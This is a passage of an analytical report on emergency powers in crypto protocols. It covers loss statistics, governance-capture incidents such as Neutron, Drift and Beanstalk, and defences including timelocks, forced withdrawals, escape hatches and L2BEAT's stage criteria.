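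The test measures the largest gap between the real distribution and the fitted curve. Here the gap is 0.150, so for some size of loss, the share of incidents below that size differs from the curve's prediction by 15 percentage points. To judge such a gap, *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and fits the law to each one again. The p-value is the fraction of these data sets with a gap at least as large as the real one. A p-value below 0.001 means that fewer than one artificial data set in a thousand fits as badly as the real data, so the power law isn't plausible. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* rejects the law unless the p-value is above 10 percent. In many other tests a small p-value supports the researcher's idea, which may explain the confusion.

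In a talk, Elem and Talmon infer from the fitted exponent of 1.33 that the average loss is finite but the variance of losses is infinite. This inference depends on which of two conventions they used for the exponent and on whether losses follow a power law.

Losses are concentrated in a few cases whether or not they follow a power law, but one statistic about that concentration is misleading. Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Executive Summary* attributes 80 percent of all losses to the top 1.4 percent of cases, or about ten of the 705. The ten collapses like Terra's make up 78 percent of the total, so the statistic mostly describes losses that no emergency power could have prevented.

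### Did success rise from 10.9 to 82.5 percent?

In *Legitimate Overrides*, a forum post that presents the project, Elem writes that the success rate of interventions rose from 10.9 percent in 2024 to 82.5 percent in 2025. The project's website uses the same two numbers for the average share of at-risk money saved. According to Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Efficiency & Success*, interventions within 60 minutes of detection saved 82.5 percent, those between 1 and 24 hours saved 38.1 percent, and later ones saved 10.9 percent.

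One chart caption on Legitimate Intervention Framework gives this pair of figures for fast and slow interventions, and another gives it for recent and early ones. The two comparisons are very unlikely to produce the same figures to a tenth of a point. The version about speed is more detailed, so the claim about 2024 and 2025 is probably a mistake. Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Mechanisms of Intervention* reports a much smaller improvement for keyholders, from 45 percent before 2022 to 68 percent after 2023.

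The claim that fast interventions saved 82.5 percent also has problems. At least half of the keyholders' interventions in the close study took about 30 minutes or less. If the claim were true, the keyholders' average should be roughly 40 percent or more even if their slower interventions had saved nothing, but it is 38.0 percent. The two figures may come from different sets of cases. The website's case counts are also inconsistent, with 157 successful overrides but only 130 interventions.

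Most interventions saved either more than 80 percent of the money or less than 20 percent, so few were close to the average of 38 percent. This is what one would expect if some attacks leave plenty to save and others end before anybody can respond. A faster team would help only when there is still money left to save.

### How long defenders have

Pausing a contract in time is harder than freezing stolen funds in time, because a thief may empty a contract in one transaction and then keep the money for weeks. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) covers 255 thefts worth 4.04 billion dollars. The fastest thief began moving the stolen money after two seconds, and in about 76 percent of cases the money had moved before any public report. Global Ledger's earlier report on the first half of that year, *How Fast Is Crypto Laundered?* (2025), put the thieves' average head start at 20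 hours. Global Ledger sells software for tracing funds, so it has an interest in making thieves look fast. Still, it found that about half of the funds remained unspent, so a late freeze could still catch some of the money, though only about 7 percent came back.

Teams used to pause contracts slowly. In a 2022 survey of attacks from 2018 to 2022, 87 of 183 victims could pause their contracts, but only 51 of these did so within 48 hours, and only one did so within the first hour. The newer study's 30-minute median for keyholders suggests that teams have become much faster, but it measures from the first alert, whereas the older survey measures from the start of the attack.

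The survey also found that harm was lower when victims paused quickly and disclosed the attack. It found no strong evidence that having an audit and a pause function beforehand reduced harm. The sample was small, but the result makes sense because a pause function has no effect until someone uses it.

In 56 percent of those attacks, the attacker put a contract on the ledger and used it in a later transaction. Defenders could have inspected the contract in between, though they had only about an hour on average when the attack targeted an application's financial design. *LookAhead* (2024) found that most attacks still followed this pattern.

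Newer tools detect attacks far faster than people can. The system in *Protecting DeFi Platforms against Non-Price Flash Loan Attacks* (2025) detected all 20 of the past attacks it was tested on, in about 150 milliseconds on average. It monitors pending transactions and tries to disrupt an attack before it goes through. Attackers can avoid such a tool by sending transactions privately to whoever builds the next block, as they did in at least 18 incidents in the 2022 survey.

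A pause can't undo an attack in an earlier block, even if that block isn't final yet. *DeFiFusion* (2026) is therefore too optimistic when it argues that its detector, which needs seconds, leaves enough time to pause a contract because blocks take seconds to minutes to become final. The detector could still help against thefts that take several transactions.

### How prices respond

The standing cost in Elem and Talmon's formula assumes that emergency powers lower a token's value, but the available price studies mostly measure reactions to thefts. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025) found that victims' governance tokens fell by 13.5 percent on average, and that the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the tokens (55 percent). These indirect losses made up 74.4 percent of total losses, nearly three times as much as the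 thieves took. If the token falls on the news anyway, a pause that saves half of the deposits may therefore prevent much less than half of the total losses.

*The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (2026) reports that ether fell about 30 percent within hours of the DAO theft, and that Ronin's token fell 20 to 22 percent within a day. Its holders were reacting to the late discovery of the Ronin theft, but the team closed the bridge at the same time, so the price alone cannot show how much of the fall was due to the closure.

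*Pricing the Unprovable* (2026) separates the stages of one incident more carefully. It studies a flaw in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide transaction amounts, and measures Zcash's returns minus those that bitcoin's movements would predict. On this measure, Zcash gained 18.5 percent in the 24 hours after the first notice. It barely moved after the announcement of a repair, and fell 16.2 percent after people learned that nobody could rule out earlier exploitation. This suggests that holders worried less about the repair than about forged coins that might already exist. However, the price was already falling before that last disclosure, so the disclosure may not have caused the whole drop.

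There is less evidence about halts themselves. *Information Flow in the FTX Bankruptcy* (2024) cites an older study in which trading conditions got significantly worse after a major exchange stopped withdrawals. But customers of a failing company have reason to fear they will never be paid, while a halted blockchain may still have all its users' money.

To isolate the effect of a pause, researchers would need to compare similar thefts with and without one. Balancer's two sets of pools nearly allow this comparison, but they shared one governance token, so researchers can't use its price to measure the value of the pause.

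## Attackers who capture emergency and voting powers

A council that can replace a contract's code to recover stolen money can use the same power to steal. Elem and Talmon count this among the drawbacks of emergency powers, though their cost formula has no separate term for it.

An attacker captures a power by taking control of it, or by getting its holders to use it for the attacker's benefit. Some attackers buy or borrow enough tokens to win a vote. Others steal keys or trick keyholders into signing. Others get voters to pass a proposal that doesn't do what it appears to do. Validators process the resulting transactions like those from any other official decision, because the signatures and vote counts are valid.

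The damage an attacker can do depends on which power they capture. With only the power to pause a contract, they can interrupt service and perhaps demand a ransom, but if they can upgrade the contract, issue tokens or change the prices it uses, they can often take everything it holds.

### When an attack pays

Capture pays when the value that an attacker can extract exceeds the cost of control. A slightly fuller version allows for defenders who save some of the money and for tokens that the attacker can resell:

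p × V > C − R

V is the money the attacker can reach, p is the share they expect to get out, C is the cost of the votes or keys, and R is the resale value of any tokens they buy.

Suppose an application holds 10 million dollars, and its voting tokens trade at 2 cents. If holders of only 10 million tokens usually vote, an attacker can win with slightly more than that, which costs about 200,000 dollars at the current price. Even if the purchase doubled the average price and defenders saved 90 percent of the deposits, the attacker would spend 400,000 dollars and get 1 million. The cost of winning a vote isn't tied to the amount an attacker can take, because a voting token usually gives no claim on the deposits. Its price can collapse while the deposits remain in the application.

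Attackers can also capture decisions made by markets instead of votes. Under futarchy, a proposal passes if traders price the project's token higher on the assumption that it will pass. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives the example of a proposer who will receive 300,000 dollars for work that costs 180,000. If the proposer doesn't do the work, each token is worth 99 cents, but the proposer can keep the proposal ahead by buying every token on offer at 1.02 dollars, losing 3 cents on each. If skeptical traders sell 4 million tokens, this costs 120,000 dollars, which is less than the cost of the work. If they sell 10 million, it costs 300,000 and the proposer does better to deliver. The cost of control therefore depends on how many people bother to oppose the proposal.

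### Borrowed and bought votes

Beanstalk, which issued a stablecoin, gave votes to people who deposited tokens. Holders of two thirds of the votes could use an emergency procedure to put a proposal into effect after one day, before the ordinary voting period ended. In April 2022, an attacker proposed that Beanstalk hand over its assets, waited a day, and then won the vote by borrowing about a billion dollars through a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. Elem and Talmon put the loss at 182 million dollars, of which the attacker kept less than half.

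The attacker needed the billion dollars only for an instant, so control cost little more than the fees. Beanstalk counted the tokens voters held at that moment. If it had counted the tokens they held before the proposal appeared, the borrowed money would have carried no votes. The emergency path also let the proposal take effect immediately after the vote. The proposal had been public for a day, but nobody recognized it as an attack in time.

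In February 2022, Build Finance, a DAO that funded new ventures, lost control to a member who had bought its tokens and kept them. The member proposed giving themselves the power to issue new tokens, and collected enough votes to pass the proposal on the second attempt. Nobody could veto it. The member then issued more than a billion tokens, sold the DAO's holdings and made about 160 ether, worth 470,000 dollars. One author later recommended a quorum, or minimum turnout, but that would have helped only if it was higher than the attacker's own holdings.

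People without votes can lose money too. In 2026, an attacker captured the governance of the Token of Power project, issued 10 billion tokens and drained about $1.58 million in ether from a Balancer pool, according to AMBCrypto's *Governance takeover lets attacker mint 10B TOP tokens in $1.5m exploit*. The people who had supplied the pool's funds bore the loss.

### The Neutron attack

Neutron, a blockchain linked to the Cosmos Hub, was winding down. In March 2026, it announced a switch to long-term maintenance and replaced its own governance system with the standard Cosmos one, according to ChainCatcher (2026). Two applications on it, the exchange Astroport and the staking service Drop, still held more than $9 million in September.

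The attack began with a proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover". Antipov (2026) writes in a Russian news report, *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак*, that the proposal looked like an experiment with AI and governance but contained commands to change who administered the two applications' contracts. About 11 minutes before the vote closed, the attacker bought 31.62 million NTRN, Neutron's voting token, for $20,199 and staked it. After the proposal passed, the attacker installed new code in ten contracts and began to empty them. The active part of the attack took about 24 minutes.

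Astroport and Drop had their own multisig, but the chain's voters could overrule it. A depositor who had checked only the applications' keyholders would have missed the weakest point, which was the chain's voting system. Neutron also counted tokens that had been staked for only minutes, and nothing delayed the result long enough for the keyholders to react. The attacker used an expedited proposal, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026). The Beanstalk attacker also used a fast-track process.

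White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* puts the cost of the attack at 20,200 dollars and the assets in the two applications at 9.5 million, about 470 times as much. The attacker took 1.8 million dollars, about 89 times the cost. Antipov cites an estimate by the security firm GoPlus that all the staked NTRN was worth about 113,000 dollars. At the price the attacker paid, the purchase was less than a fifth of that stake, but a share that size can decide a vote if few others take part.

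Validators limited the loss by stopping two chains. They paused Neutron first and then the Cosmos Hub, where the attacker had moved some of the money. The figures in Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, show where it was:

| Location | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Stuck on Neutron | About 5.0 |
| In ATOM, the Hub's coin, at the attacker's address | 2.2 |
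| At the attacker's Ethereum address | 1.8 |
| On its way through the exchange network THORChain, due for a refund to the Hub | 0.3 |

The Hub was down for 24 hours and 48 minutes, until noon UTC on September 23, although nobody had attacked it. During the halt, its validators arranged to move the attacker's ATOM to a multisig controlled by companies that run validators, so that the victims could get it back. White gives the amount as 1.73 million ATOM, while Antipov and Whale Alert give about 1.23 million. The lower figure is more likely, because with it the amounts in the table add up to 9.3 million dollars, exactly what Toon says the attacker took from the two applications. With 1.73 million ATOM, the total would be more than 10 million dollars.

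The Hub's halt protected about 2.5 million dollars and prevented every other ATOM holder from making transactions for a day. Without it, the attacker could probably have moved the rest of the ATOM to Ethereum by the same route. But the validators also showed that they could take coins from an address within about a day, without its owner's signature. On Sui, validators and stakers took about a week to decide on a similar transfer.

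Control of a fading project can become easy to gain even if nobody buys votes. Abracadabra issued a stablecoin that lost most of its backing after several hacks. In June 2026, a vote with very low turnout gave a new group "stewardship" of the project, according to White's *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks*. In July, wallets under the project's control moved about 8.3 million dollars in treasury assets without explanation. One commentator called this looting, though the transfers alone don't prove it. Only two wallets voted on the later proposal to wind the project down.

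### Tricking the keyholders

Elem and Talmon cite a study that attributes more than $300 million in DAO losses to flash loans, manipulated votes and coercion. An attacker tricked two keyholders at the exchange Drift and took nearly as much in about 12 minutes.

In an earlier attack, in October 2024, the lending application Radiant Capital lost about 50 million dollars. Transferring ownership of its lending pools required approval from three of its eleven keyholders. Hackers infected the computers of at least three developers, who saw ordinary transactions on their screens but approved the hackers' transactions on their signing devices. Radiant had no mandatory delay on ownership transfers, which would have given someone time to notice the new owner before the money left.

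Drift, an exchange on Solana, had a security council of five, and any two members could change its administrator, add new kinds of collateral, choose price sources and adjust withdrawal limits. These changes took effect immediately. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an attacker tricked two members into signing a transfer of these powers.

Signatures on Solana usually expire within about 90 seconds, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*. The attacker used a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, to collect approvals and use them later. On March 27, 2026, Drift replaced a council member, which made the earlier approvals useless, but the attacker had new ones within three days. BlockSec suggests that the change may have helped the attacker, because signers expect unusual requests while a council is being reorganized.

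On April 1, the attacker submitted the two transactions about two seconds apart and became Drift's administrator. The attacker then had Drift accept a nearly worthless token as valuable collateral, loosened the withdrawal limits and took out real assets in 31 withdrawals. BlockSec put the losses at $285.3 million, and Drift's *recovery plan for affected users* later put them at $295 million. Drift suspended trading and borrowing after the attack.

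Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) quotes Drift's first statement, which described "a rapid takeover of Drift’s Security Council administrative powers". The attackers got in through the council, and the takeover was almost impossible to stop because there was no delay. A one-day delay would have given Drift far more than 12 minutes to react, though somebody would still have had to notice. The unusual accounts linked to two council members had been visible on the ledger since March 23.

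A delay might have helped more than better training for the signers. Drift says the operation lasted six months and people working for the attackers met its contributors in person, according to index.vn's *north korea linked group carried out a six month operation*. Drift first suspected the North Korean group behind the Radiant theft. In June, Drift (2026) reported that the security firm Mandiant had attributed the attack to a North Korean group it labels UNC6862, which has ties to other state hackers. Drift's earlier statement used a different label, so different teams may have carried out the two thefts.

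### Misleading proposals

Tornado Cash is a service that mixes users' deposits to hide where their crypto came from. In May 2023, its token holders approved an attacker's proposal that appeared to repeat an earlier, harmless one. After the vote, the attacker replaced the proposal's code. The new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes. There were only about 700,000 legitimate votes, so the attacker gained full control of governance.

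Tornado Cash had a delay between votes and their effect, but the delay didn't help because the code people could inspect during it was harmless. It lacked a check that the code hadn't changed since the vote. The attacker took some of the voting tokens that members had locked up, but couldn't access users' deposits in the main mixing pools because no vote could change those contracts. The attacker later proposed to give control back, and that proposal also passed.

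Some proposals succeed because nobody reads them. Hypernative (2026) describes a low-turnout vote at BonkDAO that gave an attacker the treasury's funds, with no delay or second check before the transfer. Earlier that year, an attacker tried a similar approach with hyUSD, a token that had been dormant for more than a year. The proposal would have replaced two core contracts with unverified code and exposed about $80,000 in deposits, plus the tokens that people had staked to back them. The developers were monitoring governance and had time to stop it. Hypernative sells this kind of monitoring, but its comparison of the two cases is reasonable, because a delay helps only if someone is watching for malicious proposals.

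### How well the defenses work

A timelock (a compulsory delay before an approved change takes effect) would have been the most useful defense in most of these cases. The Neutron and Drift attackers needed only minutes, so even a one-day delay would have given defenders far more time to respond. The delay has to cover every route to the money, including votes that can overrule an application's own keyholders.

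Somebody also needs the power to cancel a harmful change once they notice it. A veto holder who can only block changes is a much less attractive target than an administrator, because a thief can't use a veto to withdraw money. But an attacker who steals the veto may be able to block repairs. One remedy is to let a large majority of voters override the veto after a longer delay, although an attacker who can buy that majority can then override it too.

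Limits on an emergency power work well if its holder can't remove them. Drift had withdrawal limits, but the council powers that attackers captured included permission to loosen them. Compound's pause guardian can't block withdrawals, whatever its keyholders sign. Elem and Talmon draw on a related principle from constitutional law, that emergency powers should have a stated purpose and no implied powers beyond it. A contract can enforce part of this principle by giving a guardian only a pause function.

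Higher thresholds make it harder to steal enough keys, but also harder to find enough honest signers in an emergency. Suppose that an attacker has a 20 percent chance of fooling each of five council members, and that each member has an 80 percent chance of being reachable within an hour. If the chances are independent, the results are:

| Signatures needed | Attacker fools enough members | Enough members are reachable for a rescue |
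|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 74% |

On these numbers, requiring three signatures is much safer than requiring two, as Drift did. Real members often use the same software and trust the same colleagues, so a trick that works on one is more likely to work on the next. The true risk at the higher thresholds is therefore greater than the table shows.

A higher voting threshold makes control more expensive, but it couldn't have made Neutron safe, because the entire stake was worth only about one eightieth of the assets it controlled. When a token is worth so much less than the assets its voters control, the project needs to return the deposits or take away the voters' power over them.

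If the holders of a power give it up after using it, attackers can no longer capture it, but this works only if the holders can't recreate it. Arbitrum's council deleted the function it had used to seize the Kelp attacker's ether, but it kept the power to write another and wrote one six months later. If holders permanently give up the power to upgrade a contract, nobody can repair a bug in it.

Solana developers have proposed making signed approvals expire by removing durable nonces, which let a signed transaction stay valid indefinitely. Deactivation is planned for 2027 (Brooks, 2026, *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit*). The change would stop attackers from collecting signatures weeks in advance. It would also force exchanges and custodians that sign offline to change how they work, and a team could no longer keep a signed emergency transaction ready for use.

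### The same delay slows a rescue

Each of these defenses can also slow down or prevent an honest intervention. If a bug costs users $10 million a day and a timelock delays the repair by two days, they lose $20 million during the delay. Projects can avoid much of this loss by separating the powers, as Euler does, so that guardians can pause the contract while the repair waits out its delay.

Separating the powers doesn't help when the rescue requires moving money. If Arbitrum's council had announced its seizure a week ahead, the Kelp attacker could have sent the 71 million dollars elsewhere before it took effect. But an attacker who captured nine of the council's twelve keys could seize money from any account, also without warning. Requiring more keys reduces that risk, while a delay long enough to protect users would make most seizures pointless.

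Neutron's depositors needed protection from a fast vote, but they also benefited from the validators' ability to halt the two chains quickly. If the validators had needed a week's notice, the attacker could have left with nearly all of the $9.3 million.

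## Timelocks, escape hatches and forced withdrawals

A delay before a change takes effect gives defenders time to cancel it. If nobody cancels it, the delay can still give users time to leave. Users have a guaranteed exit if they can withdraw their assets without anyone's permission, either before a change binds them or after the operator has stopped.

Before a change, the guarantee holds only if:

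notice period > time to notice the change + time to get a transaction included + time to withdraw

If a project gives seven days' notice but withdrawals take eight, even a user who sees the change immediately can't get out in time.

### How a timelock works

A timelock is usually a contract placed between the people who approve a change and the contract they want to change. It works in three steps:

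1. Someone with permission to propose changes submits the exact call. The timelock stores a fingerprint of the call and the earliest time it may run.
2. During the delay, anyone can read the call, and an account with the right to cancel can delete it.
3. After the delay, someone executes the call. The timelock first checks that it matches the fingerprint and that enough time has passed.

The protected contract must accept changes only from the timelock, or administrators could bypass it. The delay must also apply to changes to the timelock itself, because an attacker could otherwise cut the delay to zero first.

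### Ten days on Arbitrum

Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum network, reports its balances to Ethereum, which accepts a report unless somebody proves it wrong within 6 days and 8 hours. Withdrawals have to wait out this challenge period, and so do messages from Arbitrum's token holders to the contracts on Ethereum. L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One* gives these delays as of October 2026:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
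| Timelock on Arbitrum | 8 days |
| Message to Ethereum | 6 days 8 hours |
| Timelock on Ethereum | 3 days |
| **Total notice of an upgrade** | **17 days 8 hours** |
| Forcing a withdrawal past the sequencer | Up to 1 day |
| Withdrawal to Ethereum | 6 days 8 hours |
| **Total time to leave** | **7 days 8 hours** |

Users have 10 days to notice the upgrade and decide to leave. L2BEAT gives the exit window as 10 days in one place and about 17.4 days in another. The longer figure is the whole notice period, so a user who waits until day 15 will be too late. People who follow the votes have more time, because the final vote alone takes 14 days.

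A dispute over the reported balances can extend the challenge period to up to 12 days and 17 hours. Ethereum confirms the reports in order, so an upgrade can't reach Ethereum before a withdrawal that left Arbitrum earlier. The upgrade's message leaves Arbitrum on day 8, and forced inclusion can take a day, so users who want to be safe even in a dispute have seven days to notice the change.

Arbitrum's timelock used to last three days, which would leave five days to notice an upgrade instead of ten. The proposal to lengthen it to eight days was meant to give users more time to leave and the security council more time to stop a malicious upgrade.

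### Getting past the sequencer

A sequencer could trap users by ignoring their withdrawals. Forced inclusion prevents this by letting users submit transactions through Ethereum. On Arbitrum it works like this:

1. The user sends the withdrawal to the inbox contract on Ethereum and pays Ethereum's fee.
2. The inbox puts it in a queue and records the time.
3. The sequencer normally picks it up from there.
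4. If the sequencer hasn't done so after 24 hours, anyone can move the withdrawal into Arbitrum's official list of transactions. From then on, a report of Arbitrum's balances that leaves it out is false, and anyone can challenge it.

A day's delay is tolerable for one withdrawal but not for every message in a long exchange. L2BEAT gives the example of a dispute over balances on a network that settles on Arbitrum. The dispute can take about 60 moves, so a sequencer that delayed each one by 24 hours could stretch it to 60 days, far beyond a seven-day challenge period. Arbitrum has since added a "censorship buffer" to limit repeated delays.

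Forced inclusion also doesn't help a borrower who has to add collateral within minutes. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, a post on the forum of the layer-2 network Starknet, makes this objection and recommends combining forced inclusion with several independent sequencers. Users could then send an urgent transaction to another sequencer if one refused it, and fall back on forced inclusion if they all refused.

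Getting a transaction included doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. A recent version of Arbitrum's software has a filter that lets an authorized account mark a transaction, which then fails even if the user forced it in through Ethereum. Nobody has this authority on Arbitrum One, but the filter is active on Robinhood Chain, which the brokerage Robinhood built with the same software. Robinhood Chain held about $841 million in the summer of 2026, according to L2BEAT's *Monthly Updates* (2026).

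*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) studied 129 layer-2 projects and found that only 13.2 percent had no forced route. It also collected 32 incidents from 2022 to 2025, 19 of them sequencer disruptions. In many incidents, a forced route existed but was impractical for ordinary users, or withdrawals still depended on another part of the system that the operator controlled. The paper recommends judging these routes by whether people can use them in practice, and supporting them with tested fallbacks and public services that submit the transactions.

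### When the operator stops

A forced withdrawal still needs somebody to report the new balances to Ethereum. An escape hatch avoids this by paying users according to the last valid report. A typical design has these steps:

1. While the network is running, the operator regularly posts a fingerprint of all balances to a contract on Ethereum.
2. If the operator stops for longer than a set time, anyone can switch the contract to escape mode, and it accepts no further reports.
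3. A user submits their balance with a proof that it belongs to the last fingerprint.
4. The contract checks the proof, pays the user and marks the balance as paid.

The proof is short because the fingerprint combines the balances in pairs. With four accounts, A, B, C and D, the operator computes a fingerprint of each balance, then one for A and B together, another for C and D, and a final one from those two. To prove A's balance, a user supplies the balance, B's fingerprint and the combined fingerprint of C and D. The contract recomputes the final fingerprint and compares it with the one it has stored. For a million accounts, the user needs to supply only 20 fingerprints with the balance.

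The user needs data about the other accounts to build the proof. If the operator keeps that data off Ethereum and withholds it, the user may know their balance but be unable to prove it. Ishmaev and colleagues found that 27.1 percent of projects relied on data they did not publish on the blockchain.

Balances inside other contracts are harder to pay out. If a lending pool holds 100 dollars on the network, the escape contract can prove the pool's balance, but it needs another program, called a resolver, to divide the money among depositors. IPTF, an Ethereum group that works on privacy for institutions, calls such balances "effectively unescapable" where nobody has written a resolver. Someone with money in an escrow contract for agents' jobs would have the same problem.

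Arbitrum instead lets anyone take over the reporting, so the network's contracts can keep running. The new reporter must deposit 3,600 ether, about 8 million dollars at April 2026 prices, and loses it if the report is false. Few users have that much, but they can pool their money, and one honest reporter is enough. In about half of the projects Ishmaev and colleagues studied, only approved operators could report, so withdrawals would freeze if those operators failed.

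Leaving is much easier when the operator cooperates. In 2026, Arbitrum's token holders voted to reduce a smaller network, Arbitrum Nova, to minimal maintenance. Users got 90 days to move to Arbitrum One while Nova still worked normally.

### Leaving after losing a vote

Moloch DAO, a fund for Ethereum projects launched in 2019, let members who disagreed with a decision "ragequit". The fund waited seven days after each vote before carrying out the decision. During this time, members who had not voted in favor could destroy their shares and take a proportional part of the treasury. Members who had voted in favor could not leave until the fund carried out the decision, so nobody could approve an expense and leave others to pay for it.

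Suppose the fund has 100 shares and 1,000 ether, and members approve a grant of 300 ether. If everyone stays, each share is worth 7 ether after the grant. If members with half the shares leave before it is paid, they take 500 ether. The remaining members pay the whole grant, which leaves 200 ether for 50 shares, or 4 ether per share. Moloch's contract cancelled a proposal if departures left less than a third of the shares. At that limit, each remaining share would be worth 1 ether after the grant.

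Ragequitting works well for a fund that holds mostly ether, because the contract can divide ether exactly. It would be much less useful in a fund that had spent its money on a building or a stake in a company.

Lido introduced a similar right in 2025 for people who have no vote. Holders of LDO, Lido's voting token, control contracts that manage other people's staked ether. The owners of that ether hold a token called stETH. Under Lido's dual governance, stETH holders who object to a decision can deposit their tokens in a special escrow contract. At launch, the rules were:

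- Once the escrow holds 1 percent of all stETH, Lido's decisions have to wait at least five days. The wait grows with the deposits, up to 45 days.
- If the escrow holds 10 percent and the two sides don't settle the dispute in that time, the objectors leave. No decision takes effect until Lido has converted their stETH back into ether.

Objectors thus have a veto, but only while they are leaving. If someone paused Lido's withdrawals, for example with a GateSeal, the objectors couldn't leave and the voters couldn't lift the pause. Lido therefore has a separate committee that can break such a deadlock.

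### How many networks offer an adequate exit?

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* sorts layer-2 networks by how much control their operators have. At Stage 0, insiders can still trap or take users' money. The higher stages have these main requirements:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to exit before an unwanted upgrade | 7 days, unless the security council makes the change | 30 days, even if token holders approved it |
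| What the council may change without delay | Anything | Only errors that code can detect on the ledger |
| Who can submit proofs of fraud | At least five outsiders | Anyone |

The council must have at least eight members and need 75 percent of them to act.

In April 2026, L2BEAT named Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet, Ink and Unichain as Stage 1 networks that use challenge periods. Starknet, which proves its balances mathematically and so needs no challenge period, had also qualified for Stage 1 as of December 2025. None of these networks had reached Stage 2. Arbitrum's ordinary exit window is a third of what Stage 2 requires, and its council's power is far too broad for that stage.

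Most projects do much worse. Ishmaev and colleagues found that 111 of the 129 projects they studied, or 86 percent, could replace their contracts without giving users any time to exit. But most of the money was on networks that met at least the Stage 1 standard. Arbitrum One and Base alone held about 85 percent of the 30.6 billion dollars on a list of networks from L2BEAT in April 2026.

Starknet qualified in a weaker way. If its operator censored a user, 3 of the council's 12 members could in principle run the network instead. According to *Stage 1 requirements update*, it was unclear whether they could do this in time, and nobody had specified how a censored user should contact them. L2BEAT therefore proposed requiring Stage 1 exits to work even if the council disappears, a requirement Arbitrum One already meets.

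In April 2026, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* also relaxed the minimum challenge period, from seven days to five. The seven days allowed an estimated six for Ethereum's users to organize a fork against a hostile majority of validators, and one to submit a proof of fraud. L2BEAT decided that Stage 1 networks didn't have to withstand such a majority, since their users already trust a council that can replace everything immediately. The five days allow one to outbid attackers who bribe validators to leave out the proof, and four for network failures. In a pessimistic model, a fee of about $14 million would get the proof included within a day against an attacker willing to spend $100 billion.

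A shorter challenge period lets users withdraw sooner but gives watchers less time to stop a false withdrawal. It wouldn't change Arbitrum's ten-day exit window, because upgrades and withdrawals both have to wait for the challenge period to end.

The stages also measure only protection from insiders. In the longer explainer, also titled *The Stages Framework* (2025), L2BEAT warns that a team can easily launch a very unsafe network at Stage 2, for example by using an experimental proof system or poorly audited contracts.

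### Compound's slow repair

In late September 2021, an update changed how the lending application Compound distributed its voting token, COMP. The new code had a bug that let some users claim far more than they were owed. Deposits were safe, but the contract held about 280,000 COMP for future rewards.

Compound's developers could not stop the payments. The pause guardian could suspend borrowing and several other activities, but not the distribution of COMP. Any change to the code needed a vote and a timelock, which together took about seven days. Before the repair could take effect, somebody called a public function that moved roughly another 200,000 COMP from a reserve into the faulty contract. About $160 million worth of COMP was at risk in total. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, asked recipients to keep 10 percent as a reward and return the rest, and some did.

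The faulty update had gone through the same delay, but nobody had caught the bug in time, and the delay then held up the fix. Giving depositors time to leave didn't help either, because the loss fell on Compound's reserve of COMP and, indirectly, on everyone who held the token.

Compound needed a switch that could stop the rewards immediately and do nothing else. A shorter timelock would have been a poor remedy because it would also have given depositors less time to withdraw before a malicious upgrade took effect.

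In May 2026, Arbitrum's Security Council bypassed the ordinary upgrade process to repair a flaw in the network's timelock on Ethereum. The flaw could have made the bridge give up its permission to submit proposals, and approved upgrades would then no longer have reached the timelock. *Security Council Emergency Action*, a notice of May 24, reports that the council installed the repair less than three days after the Arbitrum Foundation alerted it. The ordinary process would have taken more than 17 days after a vote, and anyone could have studied the repair during that time to find the flaw.

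### A council can close the exit

The same power lets the council make upgrades without the ten days' notice that Arbitrum requires for ordinary ones. Token holders can't reliably vote out a hostile council, because nine of its twelve members can cancel the decision during the 17-day delay before it takes effect.

Forced inclusion doesn't protect users from the council, which can alter the inbox, the contract that users rely on to get past the sequencer. The council briefly did this to seize the Kelp attacker's ether. The change didn't interrupt anybody's withdrawal, but the council could use the same upgrade power to make the inbox refuse a user's withdrawal, or to move the user's money first.

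A Stage 2 council could not have seized the ether, because the theft exploited KelpDAO's bridge, not an error in Arbitrum's own code. A project could write an exception for stolen funds, but users would then have to trust whoever decides which funds were stolen.

### Assets that can't leave

A guaranteed withdrawal to Ethereum covers only assets that came through the network's official bridge. On the two largest networks, that was about a fifth of the total in April 2026:

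| Billion dollars | Arbitrum One | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Through the official bridge | 3.07 | 2.37 |
| Issued directly on the network | 4.35 | 3.80 |
| Through other bridges | 7.74 | 4.61 |

*Ethereum Settlement Score (ESS)*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the share at about 28 percent for the two networks. By either count, most of the money depends on someone else. Holders of USDC issued directly on Arbitrum rely on Circle to honor it, and holders of a token from another bridge rely on that bridge's operators. A small project's token may trade only on the network its holders want to leave.

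Users may also have lent out their assets. If depositors have put $100 million into a lending pool and borrowers have taken $80 million, only $20 million can leave immediately. An alarming upgrade would give borrowers a reason to repay, because they must repay to get their collateral out. But some will have spent the money or moved it elsewhere, and may not be able to return it within ten days.

### When everyone leaves at once

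The exit condition assumes that one user's departure doesn't slow another's. In a mass exit, users compete for space on Ethereum, which processes only a few dozen transactions per second. A forced withdrawal from Arbitrum needs at least two Ethereum transactions, one to send the request and one to collect the money. At 30 transactions per second, a million users could leave in about 19 hours if Ethereum did nothing else. Twenty million would need more than 15 days, longer than the ten-day margin.

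Fees would become a problem much sooner. Users with large balances would bid them up, and somebody with $50 on the network wouldn't pay $60 to withdraw it. Ishmaev and colleagues add that institutions can often leave before retail users. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small holders, who are also less likely to watch for upgrades.

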